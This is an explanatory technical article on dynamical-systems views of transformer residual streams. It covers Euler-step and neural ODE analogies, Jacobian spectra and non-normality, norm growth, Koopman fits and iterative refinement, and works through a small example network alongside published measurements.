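# Dynamical systems views of residual networks and what they imply for reading and steering transformers

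## How a transformer builds its output by adding at every layer

Most current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a score for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers, also called blocks. GPT-3 had 96 of them. The model keeps one long vector of numbers for each position, and each block changes that vector by adding another vector to it.

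*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each block starts from the vector left by the previous block, so depth in a transformer is much like time. This resemblance has drawn researchers to dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics about states that change step by step under a rule. The resemblance matters in practice for mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in that field decode the residual stream partway through the network to see which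 answer is forming, and add vectors to the stream to change that answer. Whether either practice works depends on what the remaining blocks do to the stream.

### The update

Write h_0 for the starting vector at one position, which the model looks up in a table of token embeddings, and h_l for the stream after block l. Then

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

where f_l is the update that block l adds. Over all L blocks this gives h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_L. The sum is exact, and it holds for random weights as well as for trained ones. It is also less simple than it looks. Each update is a nonlinear function of a stream that already contains the earlier updates, so deleting one term will usually change the terms after it.

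A block has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the order of operations. The block normalises a copy of the stream, computes the attention output from that copy and adds the output to the stream. It then normalises a copy of the updated stream, which now includes the attention output, runs the MLP on that copy and adds the result to the stream. So f_l is the attention output plus the MLP output.

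Normalisation here means rescaling a vector to a standard size. The arrangement above, called pre-norm, rescales only the copy and leaves the stream unchanged. The original transformer instead normalised the stream after every addition. According to *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), normalising afterwards controls the scale but can weaken the training signal that reaches early blocks, while pre-norm makes training easier but lets the stream grow without limit. Modern language models typically use pre-norm.

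Whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block removes it, which it can do only by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Certain MLP neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, as you would expect of neurons that delete information.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between token positions, because normalisation and the MLP act on each position separately. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At position t, each head assigns a weight to every position up to and including t, with the weights summing to one. It then takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions' streams, transforms the average linearly and adds the result to the stream at t.

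*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of this, with the proof checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. If no chain of attention weights leads from one position to another, a small change at the first has zero first-order effect on the second. For a single head, the effect is at most the attention weight times a constant that depends on the head and the input. The paper also proves that a position that receives very little attention can still decide the output. Hybrid models need separate treatment because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information between positions.

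The formula for h_l is therefore shorthand. The update at position t depends on the streams at earlier positions as well as on the stream at t. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, point out that when depth is treated as time, the stream at the last token is not a closed dynamical state, since other positions can affect its next update. The full state is the set of streams at all positions.

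After the last block, the model normalises h_L once more and multiplies it by a matrix that produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. These two operations are the unembedding. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the scale used in the final normalisation is held fixed, the unembedding is linear, so each logit is the sum of a contribution from the embedding and one from each block. Researchers can apply the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which is the simplest kind of lens.

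### Small changes and the Jacobian

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector to the residual stream after some block. Later blocks pass the vector along and also change their own outputs in response to it. If the vector is small enough, its total effect on the final stream is approximately linear, so doubling the vector doubles the effect, and the effects of two vectors add. The matrix that describes this effect is called the Jacobian. Each of its columns gives the change in every number of the final stream per unit change in one number of the earlier stream.

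A transformer has one such Jacobian matrix for each pair of positions that attention can connect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 interpretability paper, uses the Jacobian in this form. A small change to the stream at position t shifts the final stream at t and at later positions, and multiplying that shift by the unembedding matrix gives a change in logits.

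*Mix-LN* (2024) writes the Jacobian of a pre-norm block as the identity matrix plus the derivative of the block's update. The identity appears because the block adds its update to its input, so a small change to the input carries through unaltered. The derivative describes how that change affects the update. The Jacobian across several blocks is the product of their individual Jacobians, taken in order.

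If the stream were a single number, h, a block that adds -0.5h would shrink a nudge of 0.1 to 0.05 (contraction), and a block that adds 0.5h would stretch it to 0.15 (expansion). In a stream with thousands of dimensions, one block can shrink changes in some directions while stretching them in others. The Jacobian also varies with the input, because the derivatives depend on the stream's current value, and it gives little information about the effect of large pushes.

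### Why the stream grows

The length of a vector is its norm, and the norm of the stream tends to rise with depth. The reason is mostly geometry. Adding an update f to a stream h gives a squared norm of

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·f + ‖f‖²

When f is at right angles to h, the middle term is zero and the stream still gets longer. The stream gets shorter only when the update points against it strongly enough for the negative middle term to outweigh the last one. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that updates in a high-dimensional space are unlikely to do this consistently. Early in training, updates often point roughly the same way as the stream, and the norm can then grow almost in proportion to the number of layers.

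*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through an idealised case in which the updates are independent random vectors of length one. After L updates, the stream's expected squared norm is L, so its length is about √L. After 4 updates the length is about 2, and another unit update at right angles to the stream turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 updates the length is about 8, and a similar update turns it by about 7 degrees.

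The angle matters because normalisation removes most of the information about length before any later block receives the stream. A deep block could make up for the growth by producing larger outputs, but that requires larger weights, which most training runs penalise through weight decay. The block also receives a normalised input, so, as Figliolia and Millidge note, it cannot match its output to the stream's length at a particular token and can only be about right on average.

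Measurements on a trained model partly fit this. Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and compared the length of each update with the length of the stream. The stream grew quickly and the updates more slowly. The ratio of update length to stream length held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few blocks, whereas in the idealised case it would fall smoothly. Geometry alone does not explain the sharp drop, so training must have contributed to it.

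The same reasoning applies to a vector that a researcher adds to the residual stream. If the later blocks did not respond to it, the vector would reach the unembedding intact and shift the logits equally, whatever the depth at which it was added. Depth matters because it changes how the later blocks respond. An early addition affects them more than a late one of the same size, because the stream's norm is still small, so the vector changes its direction more, and because more blocks remain to respond. *Mix-LN* reaches a similar conclusion through each block's Jacobian, which approaches the identity as outputs accumulate in the stream and the derivative term shrinks.

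Researchers who add steering vectors to the stream to change a model's behaviour have had to allow for this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that one fixed strength would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another, so it sets the size of each added vector as a fraction of the current stream's norm, trying values from 0 to 1. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports strength relative to the typical norm at the chosen layer for the same reason.

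A fixed-size addition tends to matter less in later layers, but this isn't guaranteed. Normalisation shrinks a disturbance more when the stream vector is long, but the next linear map can enlarge it again, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) leaves it as an empirical question which effect is stronger over many layers. An addition's direction can also matter more than its size. Hu and colleagues studied questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly until they were reworded. They edited the attention output at the last token in layer 54 of 64. Edits along a direction taken from the paired original and reworded runs repaired 13 of 27 failures, while random edits of matched size repaired none in 108 tries.

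Researchers also disagree about what small late updates mean. Figliolia and Millidge allow that the answer may be nearly finished by then and need only light adjustment, but they suspect that much of the effect is an architectural defect, in which the residual stream's norm grows so large that the deep blocks' updates have little effect. They built a network in which a block's influence does not depend on the stream's norm, and it outperformed ordinary transformers by a margin that grew with depth. This is decent evidence that norm growth wastes some capacity, but it does not establish what the late blocks of an ordinary model do with the influence they have.

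### Models that do more than add

Some recent models have given up the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pair of models that keep several parallel streams at each position. If X_l stands for all of them together before layer l, the update is

X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

Here A_l combines the streams into one input for the layer F_l, C_l distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B_l mixes the streams with one another. The designers restrict B_l to non-negative matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one, which prevents the mixing step from enlarging the state. When B_l is the identity, the update is ordinary addition, and each stream gains a scaled copy of the layer's output. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) measured the mixing in the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The mixing was modest overall and close to the identity in the last 21 of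 the model's 43 layers (layers 22 to 42, counting from 0). The additive picture is therefore a fair approximation for the upper half of that model.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, departs further from the standard residual stream, which gives every layer a fixed sum of all earlier outputs. It uses a mechanism called attention residuals, which selects among representations from different depths (Kimi, 2026). Each layer receives a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, and the weights change with the input (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in inference, for a small but consistent improvement. Findings about Llama or GPT-2, which use the fixed sum, need rechecking before anyone applies them to a model like this.

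### Three views of the same sum, and a small network

Where the plain sum holds, researchers have described it in three ways. On the iterative refinement view, successive blocks improve a single estimate, so the loss of that estimate falls with depth. On the path ensemble view, the network acts like a sum of many paths, most of them short, that depend little on one another. On the circuit view, small sets of specific components, connected in a definite order, carry out identifiable computations. The additive formula is true under all three views, which differ on how a trained network uses it.

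A network small enough to work out by hand makes the views easier to compare. Its stream has two numbers, (a, b), at a single position. The number a is the logit of answer A minus the logit of answer B, so the network answers A when a is positive and B when a is negative. b is a context value, which can stand for something that attention has brought over from earlier in the text. The network has no normalisation. Elhage and colleagues also leave it out of their toy models, on the grounds that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights up to a varying scale factor.

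The stream starts at (1, 1) and passes through three blocks:

| Step | Update | State (a, b) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (1, 1) |
| Block 1 | (0, b) = (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Block 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Block 3 | (-1.5b, 0) = (-3, 0) | (-1, 2) |

The final value of a is -1, so the answer is B. Later sections will read, cut and push this network.

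## When depth can be treated as time

The residual update has the same form as one step of a common method for solving differential equations. A differential equation, dx/dt = φ(x, t), gives the velocity φ of a state x at every time t. Euler's method follows the resulting path by computing the velocity at the current point, moving in that direction for a short time Δt, and repeating:

x_(n+1) = x_n + Δt φ(x_n, t_n)

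If a block's update f_l equals Δt times a velocity, the block takes one Euler step and depth corresponds to time. In 2017, Weinan E proposed this view of deep networks, as did Eldad Haber and Lars Ruthotto. In 2018, Chen and colleagues introduced neural ODEs (ordinary differential equations), models that learn the velocity and produce their output by solving the equation.

Mathematicians have many theorems about differential equations, for example on when nearby paths converge. These theorems apply to a transformer only if it approximately follows a differential equation, and sharing the same form is not enough to show that it does. The steps also have to be small, and neighbouring blocks have to compute similar functions, so that the velocity changes smoothly with depth.

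### Small steps and smooth blocks

In the worked network, block 1 doubles b from 1 to 2. The corresponding equation, db/dt = b, takes b from 1 to about 2.72 in one unit of time. The block is a single full-sized step of Euler's method, which approximates that answer poorly. Smaller steps get closer, giving 2.25 with two steps, 2.59 with ten and 2.70 with a hundred.

Small steps alone are not enough, as Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, showed. They took a residual network of N blocks, divided every update by N, and compared it with a differential equation whose velocity agrees with each block at the matching time. The gap between the two paths is at most

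C (e^K − 1) / (2NK)

where K limits how strongly the velocity depends on the state, and C is the greatest rate at which the velocity changes along the path. More blocks make N larger, which should close the gap. But if neighbouring blocks do unrelated things, the velocity has to change by a fixed amount in a time of only 1/N. C then grows in proportion to N and cancels the gain.

In one counterexample, each of the network's N blocks has a single weight, alternately +1 and −1, and its update is the square of that weight divided by N. Every block therefore adds 1/N, and the whole network moves the state by 1. A continuous version has to pass through zero between +1 and −1, and the velocity vanishes there. If the weight changes linearly, the average velocity is 1/3, so the state moves by only 1/3 over one unit of time. The two results differ by 2/3 however many blocks the network has.

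Sander and colleagues also proved that a residual network with linear blocks converges to a differential equation as it gets deeper, provided that neighbouring layers start with similar weights and the initial loss is small. Under these conditions, training keeps the weights of neighbouring layers close. The paper leaves the nonlinear case open.

The most relevant theorem for transformers is in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026). AdamW is the optimiser that most developers of large language models use. The theorem allows independent random starting weights in every layer because the proof averages over heads. With many heads, a layer's output is close to an average over a distribution of possible heads, and that distribution can vary smoothly with depth even when no individual head does. For L layers and H heads, the transformer's distance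 from the differential equation shrinks at the rate 1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) H^(1/2)).

The theorem's model is very different from a GPT-style one. It has attention but no MLPs, normalisation or causal mask (which stops a position from attending to later ones), and it divides each update by the number of layers, L. Gibson and Reisinger note that dividing by √L instead leads to a stochastic differential equation, whose paths include random noise. The standard residual update has no divisor, so in an ordinary transformer, training would have to make the steps small.

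### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Sander and colleagues tested image networks by running them backwards. If each block's update is a small step, subtracting the update computed at the block's output nearly recovers its input. Training a standard 101-layer network on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, failed when they used states recovered this way in a stage of 23 blocks, but training succeeded in much deeper networks on an easier dataset. The recovery error depends on the size of the updates and hardly at all on whether neighbouring blocks are alike, so the failure suggests that the steps of an ordinary image network are too large.

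The closest test on language models is *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), which measured the angle through which each layer of Pythia-410m, a small open model, turns the residual stream. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers each turned it by roughly the same angle, about 26 degrees. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, as it would if deeper models divided the same path into finer steps.

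The evidence for smoothness was much weaker. On a smooth path, consecutive updates point in nearly the same direction, but Liu and colleagues found that the angle between them was typically large. They did not consider this conclusive because they did not know how large the angle would be in a comparable smooth system, so they trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones with known smooth or rough dynamics. After comparing these with the language models, they concluded that most layers act like similar estimators whose errors partly average out. This interpretation belongs to the path ensemble view.

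The network in the worked example fails both tests. Its second update is at right angles to its first, and its third points in the opposite direction to the second and is three times as long.

Results can depend on how researchers measure a step. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring states correlate strongly and become more aligned as depth increases. Yet the absolute length of the steps also rises, most steeply in the last third of the model. Both can be true because the state vectors also get longer with depth. A claim that a model "settles" in its late layers is therefore unclear unless the writer says which of these quantities they mean.

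Transformers can still be made smooth in depth without performing worse. *Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which every attention and MLP weight is a function of a continuous layer index, and this model performed as well as ordinary transformers or better. Ordinary training, however, does not seem to produce this smoothness. The middle layers of trained language models meet the small-step condition fairly well but the smoothness condition poorly, and the first and last layers do not meet even the small-step condition.

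### Discrete steps and contraction theorems

A transformer is a discrete system whether or not a differential equation approximates it. Each block maps the streams at all positions to new streams, and the next block applies a different map. This description always holds, but it supports fewer conclusions than a differential equation would. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, and an attractor is a set of states that nearby paths approach as time increases without limit. Both ideas normally assume that a single rule applies repeatedly. In a transformer, block 11 may change a state that block 10 would leave alone, and the process stops after a few dozen blocks. The worked network has no state that all its blocks leave unchanged, because block 2 always adds 1 to a. Fernando and Guitchounts describe "attractor-like" paths in Llama's lower layers, and the "-like" matters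 because a finite stack of different blocks doesn't meet the usual assumptions behind the word "attractor".

Contraction theorems show how much the stronger assumptions can deliver. Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, applies one to transformers. It assumes that every layer uses the same function f with a step of 1/N, and that for some negative number λ, any two states x and y satisfy

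(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ λ ‖x − y‖²

This means that the velocities always bring two states closer together. The theorem shows that, under the differential equation, the distance between any two paths after time t is at most e^(λt) times the initial distance. If a transformer met these assumptions, small changes to the stream would shrink by the output. But t runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of layers, so extra layers do not improve the guarantee. With λ = −1, the theorem guarantees only that a disturbance ends at no more than 37% of its original size.

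A contracting differential equation guarantees contracting layers only if the step between layers is short enough. The rule f(x) = −3x pulls every state towards zero, but a step of length 1 turns x into −2x, which doubles distances. The layers are certain to contract if the step is shorter than 2|λ|/K², where K again limits how strongly f depends on the state. Fein-Ashley states that for small enough steps the layers contract at the same exponential rate as the equation, but in general they may contract more slowly. The paper checks how closely Euler steps track the equation on a synthetic ten-dimensional linear system chosen to be stable, so it does not show whether any trained transformer satisfies the assumptions. Measurements described below suggest that trained transformers do not, because every layer examined expands changes in some directions.

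Other theorems use a picture developed by Geshkovski and colleagues, in which tokens are particles that move on the surface of a sphere and influence one another through attention. Because attention averages over tokens, it can draw them together. In simplified models, typically with the same attention weights at every depth and no MLPs, the theorems show that tokens gather into clusters as depth goes to infinity.

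Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, found that tokens sometimes become more alike with depth, but that this is not inevitable, even in existing pretrained transformers. Whether it happens depends on the eigenvalues of the weights that turn attended tokens into an attention layer's output.

### What a Jacobian's eigenvalues leave out

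Researchers can measure Jacobians in any trained model, because Jacobians require neither smooth depth nor small steps. A matrix is usually summarized by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix does not turn, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Eigenvalues can mislead about growth, as block 3 of the worked network shows. The block adds −1.5b to a and leaves b unchanged, so its Jacobian J has the rows (1, −1.5) and (0, 1).

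J can lengthen or shorten small changes even though both its eigenvalues equal 1. It maps a nudge in the direction (1, −2) to (4, −2), which is twice as long, and a nudge in the perpendicular direction, (2, 1), to (0.5, 1), which is half as long. These factors, 2 and 0.5, are the singular values of J, the largest and smallest factors by which the block can stretch a small change.

In a normal matrix, which has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, the singular values are the magnitudes of the eigenvalues. J is non-normal and has only one eigenvector direction, (1, 0). The stretching occurs because b affects a but a does not affect b. Any model in which one component writes something that another later reads can have the same property.

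Singular values also lead to a measure of how many directions matter. If σ_i are the singular values, let p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j², the share of the total squared stretch that belongs to direction i. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

A matrix that stretches k perpendicular directions equally and erases the rest has an effective rank of k. For block 3, the shares are 0.94 and 0.06, and the effective rank is 1.25. A low effective rank means that most of the response to small random changes lies along a few directions. The matrix may still preserve all the information in its input, as block 3 does, because it is invertible.

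### Jacobians of three language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also examined two earlier checkpoints of OLMo, one from before any training. That untrained checkpoint has the same architecture but random weights, so it helps separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

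The Jacobians are exact for an artificial case in which each block receives only the last token's stream. A lone token can attend only to itself, with a weight fixed at 1. The calculation therefore covers the MLP and a reduced form of attention, leaving out the influence of other positions and any effect of a small change on where the model attends.

One of their measures, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the directions in which those inputs come out. It equals 1 when the two sets match, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 when they are unrelated. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a shift from rotation-dominated early layers to near-symmetric late ones. "Rotation" is a loose label, because a pure rotation is a normal matrix. The low early values show strong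 non-normality, meaning that the most-stretched inputs come out pointing in other directions.

They also report that about 98% of eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which indicate rotation within a plane. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a random 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

The late layers look symmetric mainly because the identity matrix makes up more of their Jacobians. When the researchers subtracted the identity, leaving only the derivative of the block's update, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, so this derivative is far from symmetric even in the late blocks. Its size relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52, as expected given the growth of the stream's norm.

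Contraction fails at every depth, even in Llama's middle layers, where expansion is least common. There, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian have magnitude greater than 1.

The measurements also suggest that Llama's Jacobians do not change smoothly from layer to layer. If neighbouring layers had nearly equal Jacobians, the directions in which one layer writes most strongly would overlap about as much with the next layer's most-stretched inputs as with that layer's own. In Llama's late layers that overlap would be around 0.56, the average self-alignment there. The measured overlap between neighbouring layers averages 0.016 across the model, no better than chance, and peaks at 0.068. Trained OLMo shows somewhat more coordination in its middle layers. Evidence from other measures is mixed. Fernando and Guitchounts cite a 2025 study of more than 30 models by Aubry and colleagues,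 which found that singular vectors do align across layers, and more so in models that score better on benchmarks.

The researchers multiplied the layers' Jacobians together to estimate how sensitive the network's output is to its input. In Llama, the product has an effective rank of 6.7 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. In Gemma, the product's effective rank is 5.9 out of 2,560. Most small changes at the input therefore reach the final stream as changes along a handful of directions.

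Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that only about seven directions "survive" is too strong, because the others may pass through with less gain. The figures also don't measure information that reaches the output through attention from other positions.

Over the full course of training, the OLMo model's end-to-end effective rank falls from about 326 to about 42, so its response narrows roughly eightfold. Fernando and Guitchounts call the drop two orders of magnitude, but they compare the trained network's full product with a single layer of the untrained one. The true drop may exceed eightfold, because the calculation keeps only 512 singular values, which caps the untrained figure.

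They then asked whether the eigenvalues or the non-normal structure causes the narrowing. Any square matrix can be written in Schur form as Q(Λ + N)Q*, where Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues, N has entries only above the diagonal, and Q changes the coordinates without stretching anything. Scaling N changes the non-normality but not the eigenvalues. For block 3, Q is the identity and the −1.5 is the only nonzero entry in N. Setting N to zero turns the Jacobian into the identity matrix, which has an effective rank of 2.

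The researchers did this to every layer's average Jacobian and multiplied the results again. The unchanged values differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate calculation.

| Effective rank of | N removed | N unchanged | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, all layers | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, all layers | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
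| Block 3 of the worked network | 2 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

In the three trained models, removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold. In the untrained OLMo model, changing N made almost no difference. Replacing each N with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank further, to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the narrowing depends on how training arranged these entries. Fernando and Guitchounts also kept N and replaced Q with a random choice. Llama's effective rank rose only to 16.5, but OLMo's rose to 305, which suggests the narrowing arises differently in the two models.

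This is good evidence that eigenvalues alone cannot predict how far a small change will spread. But it comes from a calculation on matrices, and nobody ran a language model with its non-normal structure removed. With N removed, Llama's figure of 45 is still far below 4,096, so the eigenvalues must also narrow the response.

### Fitting a linear model to depth

Some researchers fit a single matrix to the steps a model takes on many inputs, rather than computing a Jacobian for each input. The theory behind this comes from Bernard Koopman, who in 1931 proposed following measurements of a system instead of its state. With the right measurements, a nonlinear rule can become linear. For example, squaring a positive number x is nonlinear in x but linear in log x, which it doubles.

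Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, used the simplest version, in which the measurements are the numbers in the stream. They ran 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, through Qwen2.5-3B. For each subject, they fitted one matrix to predict every layer's output from its input. The matrices explained about 99% of the variance in the interior layers and 73% in the last layer, but failed completely on the first. Results were similar for six other models of up to 8 billion parameters.

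These numbers make the network look more linear than it is, because most of the stream passes through each layer unchanged. On five subjects, the fitted matrices had an average error of 19.0% of the stream's length, while predicting no change gave 24.5%. By this rough comparison, the fit leaves more than three quarters of a typical update's length unexplained.

The method adds a compact description of how a model processes a topic. Kayal and Dashti took the 50 most active directions of each subject's matrix as its fingerprint. Fingerprints from two separate halves of a subject's questions matched 97% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. For 72% of subjects, the nearest other fingerprint came from the same broad category, compared with 24% by chance. They did not compare fingerprints with simpler summaries, such as a subject's average stream, which might identify topics equally well. They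 also did not intervene on the directions to see whether the model uses them.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, fitted a separate matrix at each layer and included nonlinear measurements of the stream. Separate matrices predicted new data better than one matrix shared across depth, which is another sign that layers apply different rules. In GPT-2 small, the error was 0.263 with separate matrices and 0.433 with a shared one. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the errors were 0.244 and 0.291.

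The advantage over Jacobians is a guarantee that the estimates improve with more data: Dhor and Chen prove that with M samples, the error in the fitted eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. In one check, when they added the logarithm of the stream's length to the measurements, an eigenvalue appeared that matched the separately measured growth of the stream to within a few per cent in all three models they tried. In GPT-2 small, the eigenvalue was 1.137 and the measured growth was 1.111 per layer.

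The guarantee assumes that the chosen measurements form a closed set, meaning that their values after a layer are linear functions of their values before it and of the attention output. Real measurements satisfy this only approximately. The method also treats attention output as an external input, although the model computes it partly from the same stream. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the attention output that was predictable from the stream, the eigenvalues moved by five to nine times the sampling error, so the "intrinsic" spectrum depends on a modelling choice.

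The researchers could estimate eigenvalues reliably, but this did not help them find the parts of the model that produce a behaviour. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which it has to name the person who receives something, a task whose circuit was already mapped. Removing the eight most relevant fitted directions at layer 9 cut the model's preference for the right name by 25%. Removing eight principal components, the directions along which the stream varies most, cut it by 60%, and removing random directions cut it by at most 7%. The selection was also unstable, since the 16 most relevant directions from one data sample overlapped with those from another by only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

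## Iterative refinement of one estimate

Researchers use "iterative refinement" for three claims. The weakest is that each block changes the residual stream only slightly. A stronger claim is that each block lowers the loss of the current guess, meaning the answer the unembedding would give at that depth. The strongest is that the network applies a single update rule repeatedly and the state converges.

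Each claim needs its own evidence because one can hold without the others. A stream can change gradually while its estimate gets worse, a repeated rule can converge on a wrong answer, and loss can fall in a few large, unrelated steps. The angles that Liu and colleagues measured in Pythia support gradual change in the middle layers, but not in the first and last. The evidence on falling loss and on a repeated rule is more complicated.

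### Estimating the same features

The idea goes back to *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016). Other groups had already found that trained residual networks often lost little performance when a layer was removed. This conflicted with what most researchers assumed at the time, that each layer of a deep network computes a new and more abstract set of features, because removing a layer should then severely disrupt the next one.

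Greff and colleagues proposed that blocks work in groups, which they called stages. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of some features, and the rest improve that estimate. A new level of features begins only where the network changes the dimension of its state, which image networks do at a few points. A transformer's residual stream has the same dimension throughout, so the proposal gives no way to tell where one stage would end and the next begin.

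Let a_k be the value of a feature after block k of a stage, and A the value it is heading for. The proposal requires that, averaged over inputs,

E[a_k − A] = 0

so the estimate may be noisy but is not biased. It follows that a block's average update to the feature is zero. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

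This result is consistent with refinement, but it does not show that the later values are better estimates. Nobody can observe A, so a test needs a stand-in for it, and the obvious one is the stage's own output. But any path tends to approach its own end point, and even a random walk does so on average.

### Why training favours steps that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made the idea a claim about loss. Let 𝓛(h) be the loss from applying the network's final classifier directly to the state h. In a language model, the unembedding plays the part of the classifier. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss after block l from its value and slope before the block:

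𝓛(h_l) ≈ 𝓛(h_(l-1)) + f_l · ∇𝓛(h_(l-1))

Here ∇𝓛 is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The terms left out are of order ‖f_l‖². Applying the same step to every block and adding the results gives

𝓛(h_L) ≈ 𝓛(h_0) + Σ f_l · ∇𝓛(h_(l-1))

Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so by making the dot products on the right negative, so that each update points against the gradient. Each block then resembles a step of gradient descent that changes the stream instead of the weights.

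The argument shows only a tendency. Training reduces the total loss, so one block can raise the loss if others lower it by more. The approximation also holds only for small updates. The worked network shows both limits. In it, a is the logit of answer A minus the logit of answer B, and the loss is log(1 + e^a) if B is correct and log(1 + e^(−a)) if A is correct.

| State | a | Loss if B is correct | Loss if A is correct |
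|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| After block 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| After block 2 | 2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| After block 3 | −1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

If B is correct, block 2 makes the guess worse and block 3 repairs it. If A is correct, block 2 improves a good guess and block 3 ruins it, so the loss does not fall steadily in either case. When B is correct, though, the network still ends with a much lower loss than it started with, and training would not penalize the temporary increase at block 2.

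The first-order sum is also inaccurate. With B correct, it adds 0.73 for block 2 and subtracts 2.64 for block 3, which predicts a final loss of −0.60. This kind of loss cannot be negative, and the true value is 0.31. Block 3's update is too large for the slope at its starting point to predict the change in loss accurately.

Block 1 leaves the current guess alone but doubles b, which block 3 then uses to push the answer towards B. If a researcher computes the gradient of the final loss by working back through the later blocks, as training does, block 1's update points against the gradient when B is correct, because raising b lowers the final loss. Block 1 would then pass as a refinement step, even though it only prepares an input for block 3, as the circuit view describes. A test of falling loss therefore has to apply the classifier directly at each depth.

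### The tests on image classifiers

The experiments by Jastrzębski and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest because they used image classifiers that were small by current standards. Most of the results come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network, ResNet-110, had 54 residual blocks in three stages.

The main measurement was the cosine between each block's update and the gradient of the loss. A cosine of −1 means the update points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and 0 means it is perpendicular to the gradient. The average cosine was negative for every block in all four architectures and more negative in late blocks, reaching about −0.1 in the last block of ResNet-110.

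In ResNet-110's earlier stages, the state has the wrong shape for the classifier, so gradients have to pass back through later blocks, and the objection from block 1 applies. In the last stage, the researchers could attach the classifier directly to each state. The cosines were negative there too, and accuracy rose gradually from block to block. The evidence that loss falls is therefore strongest for the late blocks.

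Early blocks often behaved differently. In two of the architectures, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing the first one ruined the network's performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that these blocks learn new representations. The effect was milder in the two architectures that had extra layers between stages, apparently because those layers made much of the change to the representation.

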